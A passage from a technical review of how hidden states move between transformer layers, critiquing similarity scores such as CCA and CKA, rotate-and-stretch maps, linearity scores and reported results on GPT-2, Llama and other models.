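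Kornblith and colleagues object strongly to using CCA even for that purpose. They prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear transformations, as CCA is, gives the same value for every layer with at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and so is uninformative for those layers. In terms of C, the patterns at both layers then span all the variation possible across so few prompts, so every canonical correlation is 1 and the least-squares map fits perfectly whatever the network does.

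Their other main objection concerns scale. CCA gives the same score to layers that agree only in their strongest directions and to layers that agree only in their weakest, although networks trained from different random starting points tend to share the strong ones. Kornblith and colleagues prefer centred kernel alignment (CKA), which for centred data can be written as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ σ₂ᵢ² Cᵢⱼ² σ₁ⱼ² / √(Σᵢσ₂ᵢ⁴ · Σⱼσ₁ⱼ⁴)

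CKA weights each overlap by the variance on both sides. In the toy example with the swap, CKA is 0.08, while the average canonical correlation is 1. CKA comes closer to measuring what the rotate-and-stretch map requires, but it squares the entries of C, so it does not detect a reversed sign.

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a network from different starting points and checked how often a layer's closest match in another copy was at the same depth. They did this for 10-layer image classifiers and for the encoders of translation transformers.

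| Score | Image classifiers | Transformers, after the skip connection's sum |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average correlation) | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| SVCCA (average correlation) | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| Least-squares fit | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| CKA (linear) | 99.3% | 73.6% |

CCA's results on the image classifiers look very poor, but it beats linear CKA on the transformers' residual stream. The transformer data had 75,804 tokens and layers of equal width, which probably helped CCA. So the criticism is most serious for small samples and wide layers, and weaker for studies with many more prompts than dimensions. The test also compares separate networks. Within one network, the skip connection already makes neighbouring layers similar, and its effect appears as stripes of high similarity in Raghu and colleagues' plots of a residual network.

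### Many maps produce the same cloud

Matching the second moments leaves a great deal of freedom. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* describes half of it. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) treats "whitening", which rescales a cloud until it has equal spread in every direction, and points out that one can rotate a whitened cloud arbitrarily and it will still be white. A map between two clouds can whiten the first, rotate it and then stretch it into the shape of the second. Every matrix of the form

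U₂Σ₂QΣ₁⁻¹U₁ᵀ

with Q a rotation or reflection therefore reproduces the later second moments exactly. The rotate-and-stretch map is the choice Q = I.

Mroueh (2019), in *Wasserstein Style Transfer*, discusses two other choices in a different setting, which is repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork by giving its internal features the statistics of the artwork's. With S₁ and S₂ for the two covariance matrices, one common recipe is S₂^½S₁^−½. Mroueh proposes the optimal-transport map

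S₁^−½(S₁^½S₂S₁^½)^½S₁^−½

which moves the points by the smallest average squared distance of all linear maps that match the covariances. The two coincide only if the clouds share their main directions. Earlier, the rotate-and-stretch map took a state at (2, 1) from a cloud with singular values 4 and 1 along the axes to a cloud with singular values 6 and 2, turned by 30°. The alternatives send it elsewhere:

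| Map | Where (2, 1) lands |
|---|---|
| Rotate-and-stretch | (1.60, 3.23) |
| The same, with the second later direction reversed | (3.60, −0.23) |
| S₂^½S₁^−½ | (4.23, 3.87) |
| Optimal transport | (3.22, 3.72) |

All four reproduce the later cloud perfectly. This isn't a problem in style transfer, because no feature of the photograph has a correct destination, but a hidden state has one, and finding the Q that comes closest to it requires paired data.

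In *Efficient Multi-Domain Learning by Covariance Normalization*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) encountered this problem when compressing the small linear layers that adapt an image network to a new task. They replaced each layer with a map from the main directions of its input to those of its output. For centred data, this is the rotate-and-stretch map. They warn that independently computed components "may not be aligned", so they insert a small trainable matrix between the two halves, where C appears above. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by up to 4 percentage points, even though they still fine-tuned the two outer matrices. This is indirect evidence about language models, but it shows that the identity is a poor choice for the middle factor in a real network.

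Anyone who needs both the right cloud and good individual predictions can compromise by choosing the matrix Q with the smallest error. That matrix is WZᵀ, where WDZᵀ is the SVD of Σ₂²C. Finding it is a version of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, whose solution Kornblith and colleagues give. Like least squares, this choice of Q uses the pairing of prompts, but it doesn't narrow the cloud.

For neighbouring layers without paired data, optimal transport seems a more natural default than Q = I, because the skip connection keeps states close to where they were and optimal transport assumes the least movement. However, the maps no longer chain exactly across several layers.

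### Signs and small gaps

The rotate-and-stretch map also depends on details of the decomposition that the data barely determine. The sign of each singular vector is arbitrary, as the table of alternatives illustrates, and a wrong sign adds 4σ₂ᵢ² to the error, the largest amount possible for that direction. Comparing the clouds may not reveal the mistake, because a cloud that is symmetric along some direction looks the same when reflected along it. With paired data, one can easily avoid the mistake by choosing each sign so that v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ is positive.

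Nearly equal singular values cause more trouble, because a small change in the states can then turn the main directions a lot. Suppose the states for two prompts form the matrix M₁ with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer changes both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01. Each state moves by about 1 percent of its length, but the main directions turn by about 32°. The angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/(1.01 − 1) = 2. If the first entry had been 2 instead of 1.01, the same change would have turned the directions by only about 0.6°.

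The map treats the 32° turn as real and applies it to every state. Its squared error is 0.60, or 30 percent of the total. The layer barely changes the states, so the identity baseline has a squared error of only 0.0002, about 3,000 times smaller. The least-squares and optimal-transport maps avoid this problem because they depend on M₁ and M₂ only as whole matrices, not on how the decomposition divides a near-tie into directions.

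A theorem by Davis and Kahan makes the dependence on the gap precise. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient form for a symmetric matrix S with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which changes into Ŝ:

sin θⱼ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

Here θⱼ is the angle by which the j-th direction turns, and ‖Ŝ − S‖ is the largest singular value of the change. In the example with a gap of 1, the bound is 0.02, which allows a turn of up to 1.1°, twice the actual turn. With a gap of 0.01, the bound is 2, but a sine never exceeds 1, so the theorem puts no limit on the turn.

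Wedin proved a counterpart that covers U and V together and applies to matrices that are not symmetric. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a version for the space spanned by the first r directions, which requires the change to be smaller than the gap between σᵣ and σᵣ₊₁. That space can be stable while the individual directions rotate freely within it, and the rotate-and-stretch map depends on the individual directions.

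Sarfati and colleagues report that GPT-2 medium's singular values fall over several orders of magnitude. If 1,024 values were spread evenly over four orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, each would be only 0.9 percent smaller than the last. Layers change states by much more than that. In Kayal and Dashti's measurements on Qwen2.5-3B, predicting that the state would stay the same gave an error of about a quarter of the next state's length. Part of that change is probably shared by all prompts, and the gaps between the first few singular values are much wider. Further down the list, though, pairing directions by rank is likely to be close to arbitrary.

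The classical bounds describe the worst case. *Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (2013) improves on them considerably when the change is random and the original matrix has few significant directions. This may not help much here, because a layer computes its contribution from the state itself, so the change isn't random noise.

### Tiny singular values and too few prompts

Both SVD-based maps divide by the singular values of the earlier layer. This is harmless for the prompts used in the decomposition, because the small values cancel and leave U₂Σ₂V₁ᵀ. But if a new prompt's state varies along a direction in which the original sample hardly varied, the division can greatly enlarge a coordinate that the sample provides little evidence about. Li and Vasconcelos observe that the largest singular values of such a map may mark the least important input directions. They keep only the directions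 that explain 99 percent of the variance, and Mroueh stabilises the inverses with a truncated SVD.

Least squares is more exposed to this than the rotate-and-stretch map, whose gains σ₂ᵢ/σ₁ᵢ are ratios between directions of the same rank. The least-squares map also contains terms σ₂ᵢCᵢⱼ/σ₁ⱼ that connect strong later directions with weak earlier ones. With 3,000 prompts, two unrelated patterns have a chance overlap Cᵢⱼ of roughly 0.018. If σ₂ᵢ is 1,000 times σ₁ⱼ, that overlap produces a gain of about 18. Dropping weak directions or penalising large entries is therefore nearly essential for a least-squares map.

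The sample size also affects the singular values. If the true cloud had equal spread in all 1,024 dimensions, a sample of 3,000 normally distributed states would still have singular values ranging from about 0.42 to 1.58 times the true value, by a standard result of random-matrix theory. The sample's singular values are too small in its weakest directions, so dividing by them overcorrects.

Sarfati and colleagues' noise statistics for Llama 2 7B come from 1,000 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, too few to cover every direction. The map drops any part of a new state that lies outside the directions the map covers. A least-squares map would be worse in one respect, because it would fit all 1,000 prompts perfectly, making its error on them uninformative.

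### Outlier coordinates

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every trained transformer examined so far has a few activation coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position, and nearly constant across inputs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these massive activations from outlier features, which are large in the same coordinate across many tokens.

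Last-token states mostly escape massive activations, but these can also appear on delimiters, and a chunk of text may happen to end on one. A single case is enough to do damage. The bound that *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where M is the squared length of the outlying vector, R is the total squared length of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well they line up with it. With 3,000 ordinary states of length 1 and one of length 1,000, M is 1,000,000 and R is 3,000. The first direction then accounts for at least 99.7 percent of the total, and it describes one prompt. Centring removes hardly any of it.

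Outlier features are a problem for every prompt. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, while models without them need hundreds of directions to account for as much. Centring removes the constant part of an outlier but not its fluctuations, so a coordinate near 8,000 that varies by 1 percent still has a spread of 80. Such a direction has enormous weight in the error formula, so a map that gets it right can have a tiny total error and be useless for everything else.

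Outliers also upset the pairing when they appear or disappear. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that massive activations emerge abruptly at a layer that is fixed for each model (layer 5 in Pythia 410M), and that the lengths of the token vectors even out again near the end. If a dominant new direction enters the state matrix at one of these layers, it ranks first and every existing direction drops by one rank. The map then sends the old first direction to the new outlier, the old second direction to the old first, and so on. Every product v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ could fall to near zero although no old pattern has changed, and by the error formula the map's error would be about twice that of predicting zero. The least-squares map would reassign the old directions correctly, because C still contains their overlaps, one place off the diagonal.

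## How well did the map pass its tests on language models?

Sarfati and colleagues tested their model mainly on GPT-2 medium and repeated part of the analysis on four newer models. The predicted clouds matched the true ones closely, but the map's construction guarantees most of that match. The evidence about individual prompts is weaker. The paper mentions no prompts held back from the decompositions, so the tests apparently used the same chunks of *Walden* as the decompositions did. It also doesn't compare the map's errors with those of the identity baseline.

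### How many directions matter for the next word

To study the space that the states occupy, Sarfati and colleagues wrote the state after each layer in that layer's singular basis, kept only the first K coordinates, and let GPT-2 continue from there. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence rose slowly as K fell from 1,024 to about 256, where it was about 10 percent of the average divergence between outputs for unrelated prompts.

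Ten percent is a noticeable change. The axis of their plot ends at 6, so the yardstick is probably a few units. If it is 5, the remaining divergence is 0.5, so a typical word drawn from the truncated model's distribution is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable under that model as under the original. The count of 256 may also be too low. If they truncated only the last token's state, later attention layers could have recovered some of the lost information from the other tokens' states.

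The 256 main directions turn from layer to layer, so expressing the leading ones across all 24 layers takes the full set of coordinates. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the paths as lying on a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. They don't suggest that three quarters of the space is useless.

The real layers still compute every step in this experiment, so it can't show whether a rotation and a stretch could replace them. It still gives the map some support, because pairing directions by rank is least reliable among the weakest directions, and the experiment suggests that those matter little for the next word.

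### Telling predicted clouds from true ones

To compare the clouds, Sarfati and colleagues first plotted predicted and true states along the second and third main directions, where the two sets largely overlap. They then trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on 70 percent of the points to tell predicted states from true ones, and tested it on the other 30 percent, where guessing would be right half the time.

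| Distance between layers | Starting layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 48%, 49%, 47%, 46% |
| 3 | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 51%, 53%, 55%, 55% |
| 5 | 12, 14, 16 | 56%, 56%, 61% |
| 7 | 12, 14 | 54%, 60% |
| 9 | 12 | 56% |

They call these results barely better than guessing, but the higher ones are too far from 50 percent to be chance. With 3,000 prompts, the low end of their usual range, the test set would have 1,800 points, and the standard error of the accuracy would be about 1.2 percentage points. So the predicted cloud differs slightly from the true one at longer distances.

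The bigger problem is that a linear classifier has little power to tell the two clouds apart. They have the same second moments by construction, so the classifier can separate them only through a difference in their means or in finer shape, such as lopsidedness. Even if the layers had scrambled the prompts so completely that the map's prediction for every prompt was wrong, the classifier would still do about as poorly.

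The one-layer results may contain a little information about individual predictions, because all four are below 50 percent. If the data were split by point rather than by prompt, a prompt's predicted state could be in the training set while its true state was in the test set. If the two were close together, a classifier that overfits would tend to mislabel the true state as predicted. This explanation would mean that one-layer predictions land nearer to their own targets than to other prompts' states, but it wouldn't show how near.

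### What the errors look like

Only the analysis of the residuals, the differences between true and predicted states, directly uses the pairing of prompts. It covers all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium. The mean residual was small, at most about a tenth of the standard deviation, and the distributions had nearly normal tails except in early layers. For predictions from layer 12 to layer 14, almost all of the 1,024 coordinates had similar distributions, and a plot of 32 coordinates showed no visible correlations. The variance of the residuals rose exponentially with the layer being predicted and did not clearly depend on the starting layer.

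The evidence that the error is isotropic is weaker than it looks, because Sarfati and colleagues examined the residuals in the network's own coordinates. Each coordinate mixes many of the cloud's main directions, which hides differences in the error between those directions. For example, an error could be equally large in 100 perpendicular directions and absent from the other 924. In a randomly rotated coordinate system, the variances of its coordinates would differ by only about 13 percent, and the correlations between coordinates would be about 0.1. Each coordinate would also look roughly normally distributed, because sums of many small contributions usually do.

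Quemy instead looked along principal directions, using the average paths of 25,268 vocabulary tokens through Pythia-160M, reduced to 16 coordinates, and found clear correlations. Allowing an affine map's noise to be correlated across coordinates improved the log-likelihood of held-out steps at all 12 transitions, by 2.9 to 12.3 nats per step. Even the smallest gain makes the true step about 17 times as probable. Quemy also concludes that the noise changes with the state. This is indirect evidence against the original noise formula, because the model, data and map all differ from those for GPT-2.

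### How large the errors are

The fitted formula gives a rough estimate of the size of the errors. The colour scale on the plot of log variance runs from 0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with α being an intercept if the logarithms are base 10. On that reading, the variance at layer 20 is e^(0.64 + 3.6) ≈ 69 per coordinate, so a typical error vector over 1,024 coordinates has a length of about 267. The printed formula, which uses α as a multiplier, would give a length of 155.

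Sarfati and colleagues plot the states' coordinates along the first singular direction on an axis that ends at 400. That direction should be close to the direction of the mean state, so the error at layer 20 is probably at least two thirds as long as the mean state, or about two fifths under the printed formula. In Qwen2.5-3B, Kayal and Dashti's identity baseline missed the next state by about a quarter of that state's length. The models differ and the GPT-2 figure comes from a fitted curve, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that the map beats the identity.

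The identity is a strong competitor when layers are close together. Consider a centred coordinate along a main direction that does not turn. Let its spread grow by a factor g, and let ρ be the correlation between its earlier and later values. With the earlier variance set to 1, the mean squared errors are

identity: 1 + g² − 2gρ  and  rotate-and-stretch: 2g²(1 − ρ)

For g above 1, the map does better only if ρ is greater than (g + 1)/2g. The correlation has to be above about 0.95 if the spread grows by 10 percent, but only above 0.75 if the spread doubles. The map is therefore most likely to do better across many layers, if the correlations stay high enough.

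### Why the starting layer makes no difference

Surprisingly, the rotate-and-stretch map's error does not depend on the starting layer, so the map apparently gains nothing from starting closer to the target layer. The identity baseline does gain, because its error is the distance between the two states, which is usually smaller for neighbouring layers.

In the error formula derived earlier, E = 2 Σᵢ σ₂ᵢ²(1 − v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ), the starting layer affects the error for a given target layer only through the overlaps v₁ᵢ·v₂ᵢ between prompt patterns. If the error is the same from every starting layer, the average overlap, weighted by σ₂ᵢ², must be about as high across ten layers as across one. If prompts drifted gradually around the cloud, the overlap would fall as the layers got farther apart.

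One explanation is that strong directions keep their patterns over many layers, while weak directions lose theirs at the first step. The weak directions have nearly equal singular values, so pairing them by rank could be close to arbitrary. Each weak direction would then add about 2σ₂ᵢ² to the error, regardless of the starting layer. An error spread over hundreds of these directions would look normally distributed and isotropic in the network's coordinates, and it would grow with depth because the singular values grow with depth.

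If this is right, much of the random term comes from how the map pairs directions rather than from the missing context. Computing the overlaps would test this directly. Each layer might instead add new variation that the next one removes, but the skip connection makes this less likely, because whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

### Simulated paths

Sarfati and colleagues tested the continuous version of the model by simulating its Langevin equation. They ran ten random paths from each true state at layer 12, then compared the simulated and true distributions at layers 12 to 16, plotting the first two main directions together and the third and fourth together. The simulated distributions closely follow the true ones, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to the choice of interpolation.

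This test covers four layers and four of 1,024 directions. The drift alone reproduces the cloud's second moments, so the test mainly checks whether the added noise spoils the match. If we ignore how the drift changes earlier noise, four layers add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2 per coordinate (2.4 under the printed formula). Noise of this size is hard to see along the widest directions, and the plots leave out the much narrower ones where it would show. In a set of 3,000 prompts, for example, a direction with a singular value of 100 has a root-mean-square coordinate of only 1.8, so the same noise would more than double its width.

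Quemy ran a longer simulation on Pythia-160M with a different fitted drift, starting from held-out tokens' average states and applying the model 12 times in a row. The simulated states had too little spread, 0.53 of the true value in the middle of the network and about a quarter of it after the final step. This is probably because the simulation draws new noise at every layer, whereas part of a real token's deviation persists. When each simulated token instead used the full sequence of residuals from one real token, the spread stayed between 0.93 and 1.19 times the true value until the last step. The Langevin equation for GPT-2 also assumes independent noise at every moment, but its errors won't necessarily reduce the spread.

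### Random text and untrained networks

Sarfati and colleagues also ran controls to find out which patterns depend on language and on training. Sequences of random tokens followed a path similar to that of the *Walden* chunks, which suggests that much of the movement is common to any input, meaningful or not. A linear classifier could still separate the two kinds of text at every layer, so this kind of classifier can find differences between clouds that were not constructed to match.

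In a second control, they reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values. The paths became straight and nearly parallel, and states that started as neighbours stayed neighbours. The noise formula failed because the variance no longer grew exponentially with depth and the residuals were far from normal.

The rotate-and-stretch map may still have small errors on the untrained network, even though its residuals there are non-normal. The map is exact when every prompt keeps its relative position in the cloud, and the untrained network seems to come closer to that condition than the trained one. Comparing the size of the errors in the two networks would show whether training makes the map better or worse.

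When only layers 13 to 24 were reset, the states stopped travelling once they reached those untrained layers and just spread out around their positions at layer 12. The identity baseline should do well on such layers. Both resets are evidence that training creates the systematic movement through the space, but neither measures how accurately the map predicts that movement.

### Newer models and the last layer

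The analysis gave similar results on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Sarfati and colleagues report the same form of noise, with λ ≈ 0.27 and α ≈ −5.4, so the variance grows by about 31 percent per layer, compared with 20 percent in GPT-2 medium. These statistics come from 1,000 prompts, too few to cover all 4,096 dimensions, so we can't tell from them how the map would work on new text.

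Mistral 7B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 also followed the pattern, except at the last layer, where the error was much larger than the formula predicts. Sarfati and colleagues conjecture that the cause is fine-tuning, the further training developers give a model after its main training on text.

A more mundane possibility is the final normalisation. Many researchers extract hidden states with software from the company Hugging Face. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out that in the software's code for Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry in the list of hidden states has been through this normalisation, while the earlier entries have not been normalised. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) confirms the same for GPT-2. Sarfati and colleagues say that their paths exclude the final normalisation,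 but they also say that their states come from this list, so they may have included the normalisation by accident.

Including the normalisation can produce such an anomaly. In Quemy's data, where the last transition includes it, the affine map explained 66 percent of the variance in that step, down from 91 percent in the step before. But this explanation is incomplete, because GPT-2 and Llama 2 were run through similar code and have no reported anomaly. The effect may depend on each model's learned normalisation weights.

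Ordinary pre-training can also produce an unusual last layer. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measured how much each layer turns the hidden state. Their displacement score is (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is between the layer's input and output. Llama 3.2 1B was among several open-weight models whose last layer turned the state more than the middle layers did. They then followed this jump through pre-training, using the rise in the score from the second-last layer to the last, multiplied by 100:

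| Model | After 20% of training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.03 | 11.2 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.10 | 10.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 6.06 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 4.94 | 10.3 |

The jump grew at every measured checkpoint. It also grew with the number of updates when the amount of text stayed the same. Of two 170-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the one given 20,000 updates scored 1.93 and the one given 200,000 scored 7.24. A large last step can therefore occur without fine-tuning. However, the map can reproduce a turn shared by the whole cloud, so a large turn doesn't necessarily produce a large error. The jump explains the anomaly only if the last layer also moves prompts relative to one another.

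### Later studies

Later work has studied these paths further but has not settled how accurate the map is for individual prompts. In *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, a talk at an American Physical Society meeting, the same four researchers (Liu, Sarfati and two colleagues) report that language models go through "distinct learning stages". The abstract also mentions consequences for robustness and steering, but gives no new measurements of the map.

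*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports that the paths of prompts with related meanings converge in the middle-to-late layers of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, with peak values of 0.41 to 0.58 on its convergence index. If related prompts move closer together while others do not, they probably change their relative positions in the cloud, which would violate the map's main assumption. But the convergence could also come from a stretch that is weaker along the directions that separate related prompts, which the map allows.

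Quemy's study is the closest to a direct follow-up and uses held-out data, but its linear drift is a least-squares map rather than the rotate-and-stretch map. Its results give an approximate upper limit on how well any affine map could do in Pythia-160M. At full width, the best affine map explained 45 to 92 percent of the variance in individual steps, depending on the layer. The rotate-and-stretch map is also affine but isn't fitted to reduce the error, so it should usually do worse.

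### A more decisive test

A direct test would build the singular bases from one set of prompts and use them to predict the states of another. Sarfati and colleagues' larger sets, with up to 14,000 chunks, are big enough to divide this way. Testing on a second book would show whether the bases also work for different text. For each new prompt and each pair of layers, the test would measure the distance between the predicted and true states, with the final normalisation removed.

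The test should compare the map with two baselines as well as the identity. One adds the average step to each state, and the other is a least-squares map fitted on the same training prompts. Quemy found that a shift shared by the whole cloud made up a median of 76 percent of the squared length of the steps in the averaged data, so a map could beat the identity by reproducing this shift while getting every difference between prompts wrong.

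A further control would be to score each prediction against a different prompt's true state. If the error hardly changed, the map would be predicting the overall cloud of states but nothing specific to each prompt. If the map had lower error than the average-step baseline on new prompts, it would be following individual prompts' paths. Repeating the test after correcting the signs and pairing directions by their prompt patterns would then show how much of the remaining error comes from pairing directions by rank.

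## How close to linear is a single layer's step?

A separate linear map fitted to each pair of neighbouring layers usually explains about 99 percent of the variance in the later layer's states, mostly because of the skip connection. Linear maps explain anywhere from under 10 percent to over 99 percent of the variance in the part that a layer adds, depending on the model, the layer and the measurement method.

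### The linearity score

The 99 percent figure goes back to Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They tested decoders, the transformers that predict each token from the ones before it, including models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families. With both state matrices centred, their linearity score is

score = 1 − min_A ‖AM₁ − M₂‖² / ‖M₂‖²

where min_A means the smallest value that any matrix A can achieve. The best A is the least-squares map, so the score is the share of the later layer's variance that this map explains. A score of 1 means that the step is exactly linear for these states, and a score of 0 means that no linear map beats predicting the average.

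Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers in every decoder they tested had linearity scores close to 1. The scores fell considerably when the researchers subtracted each layer's input from its output and tried to predict only what the layer added. They attribute the drop to the small size of these additions.

### Why the skip connection raises the score

The algebra supports their explanation. Write F = M₂ − M₁ for the contributions. A map B that predicts F from M₁ has the error

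BM₁ − F = (B + I)M₁ − M₂

so it makes the same error as the map A = B + I makes in predicting the whole state. The smallest possible error, E, is therefore the same in both cases. Only the variance that it is compared with changes:

whole state: 1 − E/‖M₂‖²  and  contribution: 1 − E/‖F‖²

If F is a tenth as long as M₂, its squared length is a hundredth of M₂'s, so an error of 1 percent of the state's variance is as large as the whole contribution.

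A layer can score near 1 even if its contribution is entirely non-linear. Suppose that a state is a single number x and the layer adds 0.05x² − 0.25:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later state | −2.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The contribution has no correlation with x, so the best linear map multiplies x by 1, which is the identity baseline. This map's squared error is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, and the later states have a total squared length of 20.16. The linearity score is 0.992 for the whole state and 0 for the contribution.

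Kayal and Dashti's results for Qwen2.5-3B show a similar gap in a real model. Their average error is 0.190 for the fitted map and 0.245 for the identity. Subtracting the square of each from 1 gives whole-state scores of roughly 0.96 and 0.94. The score for the contribution is about 1 − (0.190/0.245)² = 0.40.

### Changes during training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average score for the whole state fell gradually during pre-training in every open model with published checkpoints that they examined. The score seemed to rise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned seven models on three question-answering and inference tasks and on a reward-modelling task, in which a model learns to rate answers. The score rose in all 28 combinations of model and task, by between 0.004 (GPT-2 on the CommitmentBank task) and 0.382 (OPT-1.3B on yes-or-no questions).

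These two trends are not directly comparable, because pre-training lowers the score for the whole state while fine-tuning raises the score for the contribution. By the formulas above, the whole-state score can fall because contributions grow relative to the stream, even if they don't become less linear. So the results don't establish that pre-training makes a layer's own computation less linear and fine-tuning reverses this.

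Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with the Mistral architecture and penalised any difference in direction between a token's states at neighbouring layers. The linearity scores, apparently those for the contributions alone, fell at every layer, although one might expect the penalty to raise them. The models also performed better. Their average score on a set of language-understanding tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for the 650-million-parameter model and from 41.1 to 42.8 for the 150-million one. The researchers suggest that the models compensate for having more similar states by processing them less linearly. The penalty may also mainly discourage linear changes that the model can do without, which would leave a smaller but less linear contribution.

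### Multimodal models

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that process images as well as text. Both use Mistral 7B as their language model. On 16 science questions, the steps were almost perfectly linear for both text and image tokens, though linearity declined slightly across layers for LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens.

The text result is uninformative because a linear map can generally fit 1,563 text tokens exactly in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, but a linear map fitted to that many unrelated vectors would still explain about 19 percent of their variance by chance (4,096/21,964 ≈ 0.19).

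Mussabayev and Mussabayev report that the contributions are also highly linear, but their printed formula can't measure this. It subtracts the earlier states from the later ones without dividing by the size of the difference. The best map can absorb the subtracted identity, as B + I does above, so the formula gives exactly the same score as for the whole states. If their code follows the formula, this explains why the two sets of results are similar.

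### Differences between tokens

The score averages over tokens, so it can hide a few large errors. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B had a long tail, meaning the linear map was very inaccurate for a small number of tokens. They suggest these rare non-linear steps may matter a lot to the model's behaviour.

In the follow-up *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured the error for each token and tested whether it depends on how much context the token carries. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states. The reconstruction worked best from determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns. In all 13 models, tokens that carried more context tended to have smaller linear errors.

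The correlation ranged from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B, with a median of 0.37, so context accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in a typical model. The error is measured as an absolute length, so a token whose state barely moves will have a small error even if its movement is entirely non-linear. The correlation may therefore partly reflect step size. A token's identity may also be a poor guide to how much non-linear processing it needs. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, compared two sets of Wikipedia articles and found that the tokens for which GPT-2 medium most needed a feed-forward network's non-linearity were largely different in each (correlation 0.04).

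### The singular values of a fitted map

Two layers with the same linearity score can have very different maps. To compare the maps, *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) fitted a least-squares map between each pair of neighbouring layers and used the SVD to find its gains. It computed each map with the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that works even when the states don't vary in every direction.

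Their data were 2,000 passages from Wikipedia. They summarised each map with six measures, shown here for three of the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2, whose states have 768 dimensions:

| Measure | Calculation | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | Number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest | 683 | 323 | 756 |
| Spectral decay rate | Rate at which ln σᵢ falls with i | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
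| Transformation entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 6.22 | 5.77 | 6.57 |
| Anisotropy index | (Largest − smallest)/mean | 10.35 | 4.56 | 9.34 |
| Information concentration | Gini coefficient of the singular values | −0.49 | −0.61 | −0.19 |
| Residual norm | Length of the error/length of the later states | 10.89 | 15.33 | 38.40 |

The effective rank is high in the first three layers, drops to 323 at layer 3 and then climbs steadily to 756. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which the model extracts features, compresses them into something more abstract and expands them again to predict the next token.

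However, they took the states "before residual connections", so the maps describe vectors that have not yet joined the residual stream. This greatly affects the rank. If a layer's contribution always lies along a single direction in a 768-dimensional space, the map for the contribution has rank 1, but the map for the whole state is the identity plus that map and normally has rank 768. A low effective rank in the middle layers therefore suggests that those layers write to fewer directions. It doesn't show that the stream loses information there, because the skip connection still carries everything forward.

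### Impossible values in the GPT-2 results

Two of the six measures have values that their definitions rule out. One is the Gini coefficient, which is reported as negative but can only run from 0, when all the values are equal, to nearly 1, when one value accounts for the whole total. The likely cause is the order of the singular values. The printed formula requires them in rising order, but SVD software returns them in falling order, which flips the sign. For the values 1 and 3, for example, the formula gives 0.25 in rising order and −0.25 in falling order. If so, the correct coefficients are 0.49, 0.61 and 0.19, and the gains are most unequal at layer 3, which agrees with the dip in effective rank.

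The residual norms are harder to correct. A least-squares map on centred data can always do as well as predicting the average, so the length of the error divided by the length of the states can't exceed 1, but the reported values run from 8.92 to 38.40. Perhaps the table gives the length of the error without dividing. If so, the values may rise with depth only because the vectors get longer. Fu and colleagues conclude that deeper layers are less linear, but the table doesn't support this. They also say that the middle layers of decoders are the most non-linear, but the last layer has the highest residual norm.

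The dip in effective rank is better supported, because it also appears in a second measure that needs no threshold. This measure, the exponential of the entropy, is another common definition of effective rank, and it gives 503, 321 and 713 for the three layers. Fu and colleagues also resampled their data 20 times and found a dip at layers 3 to 6 every time.

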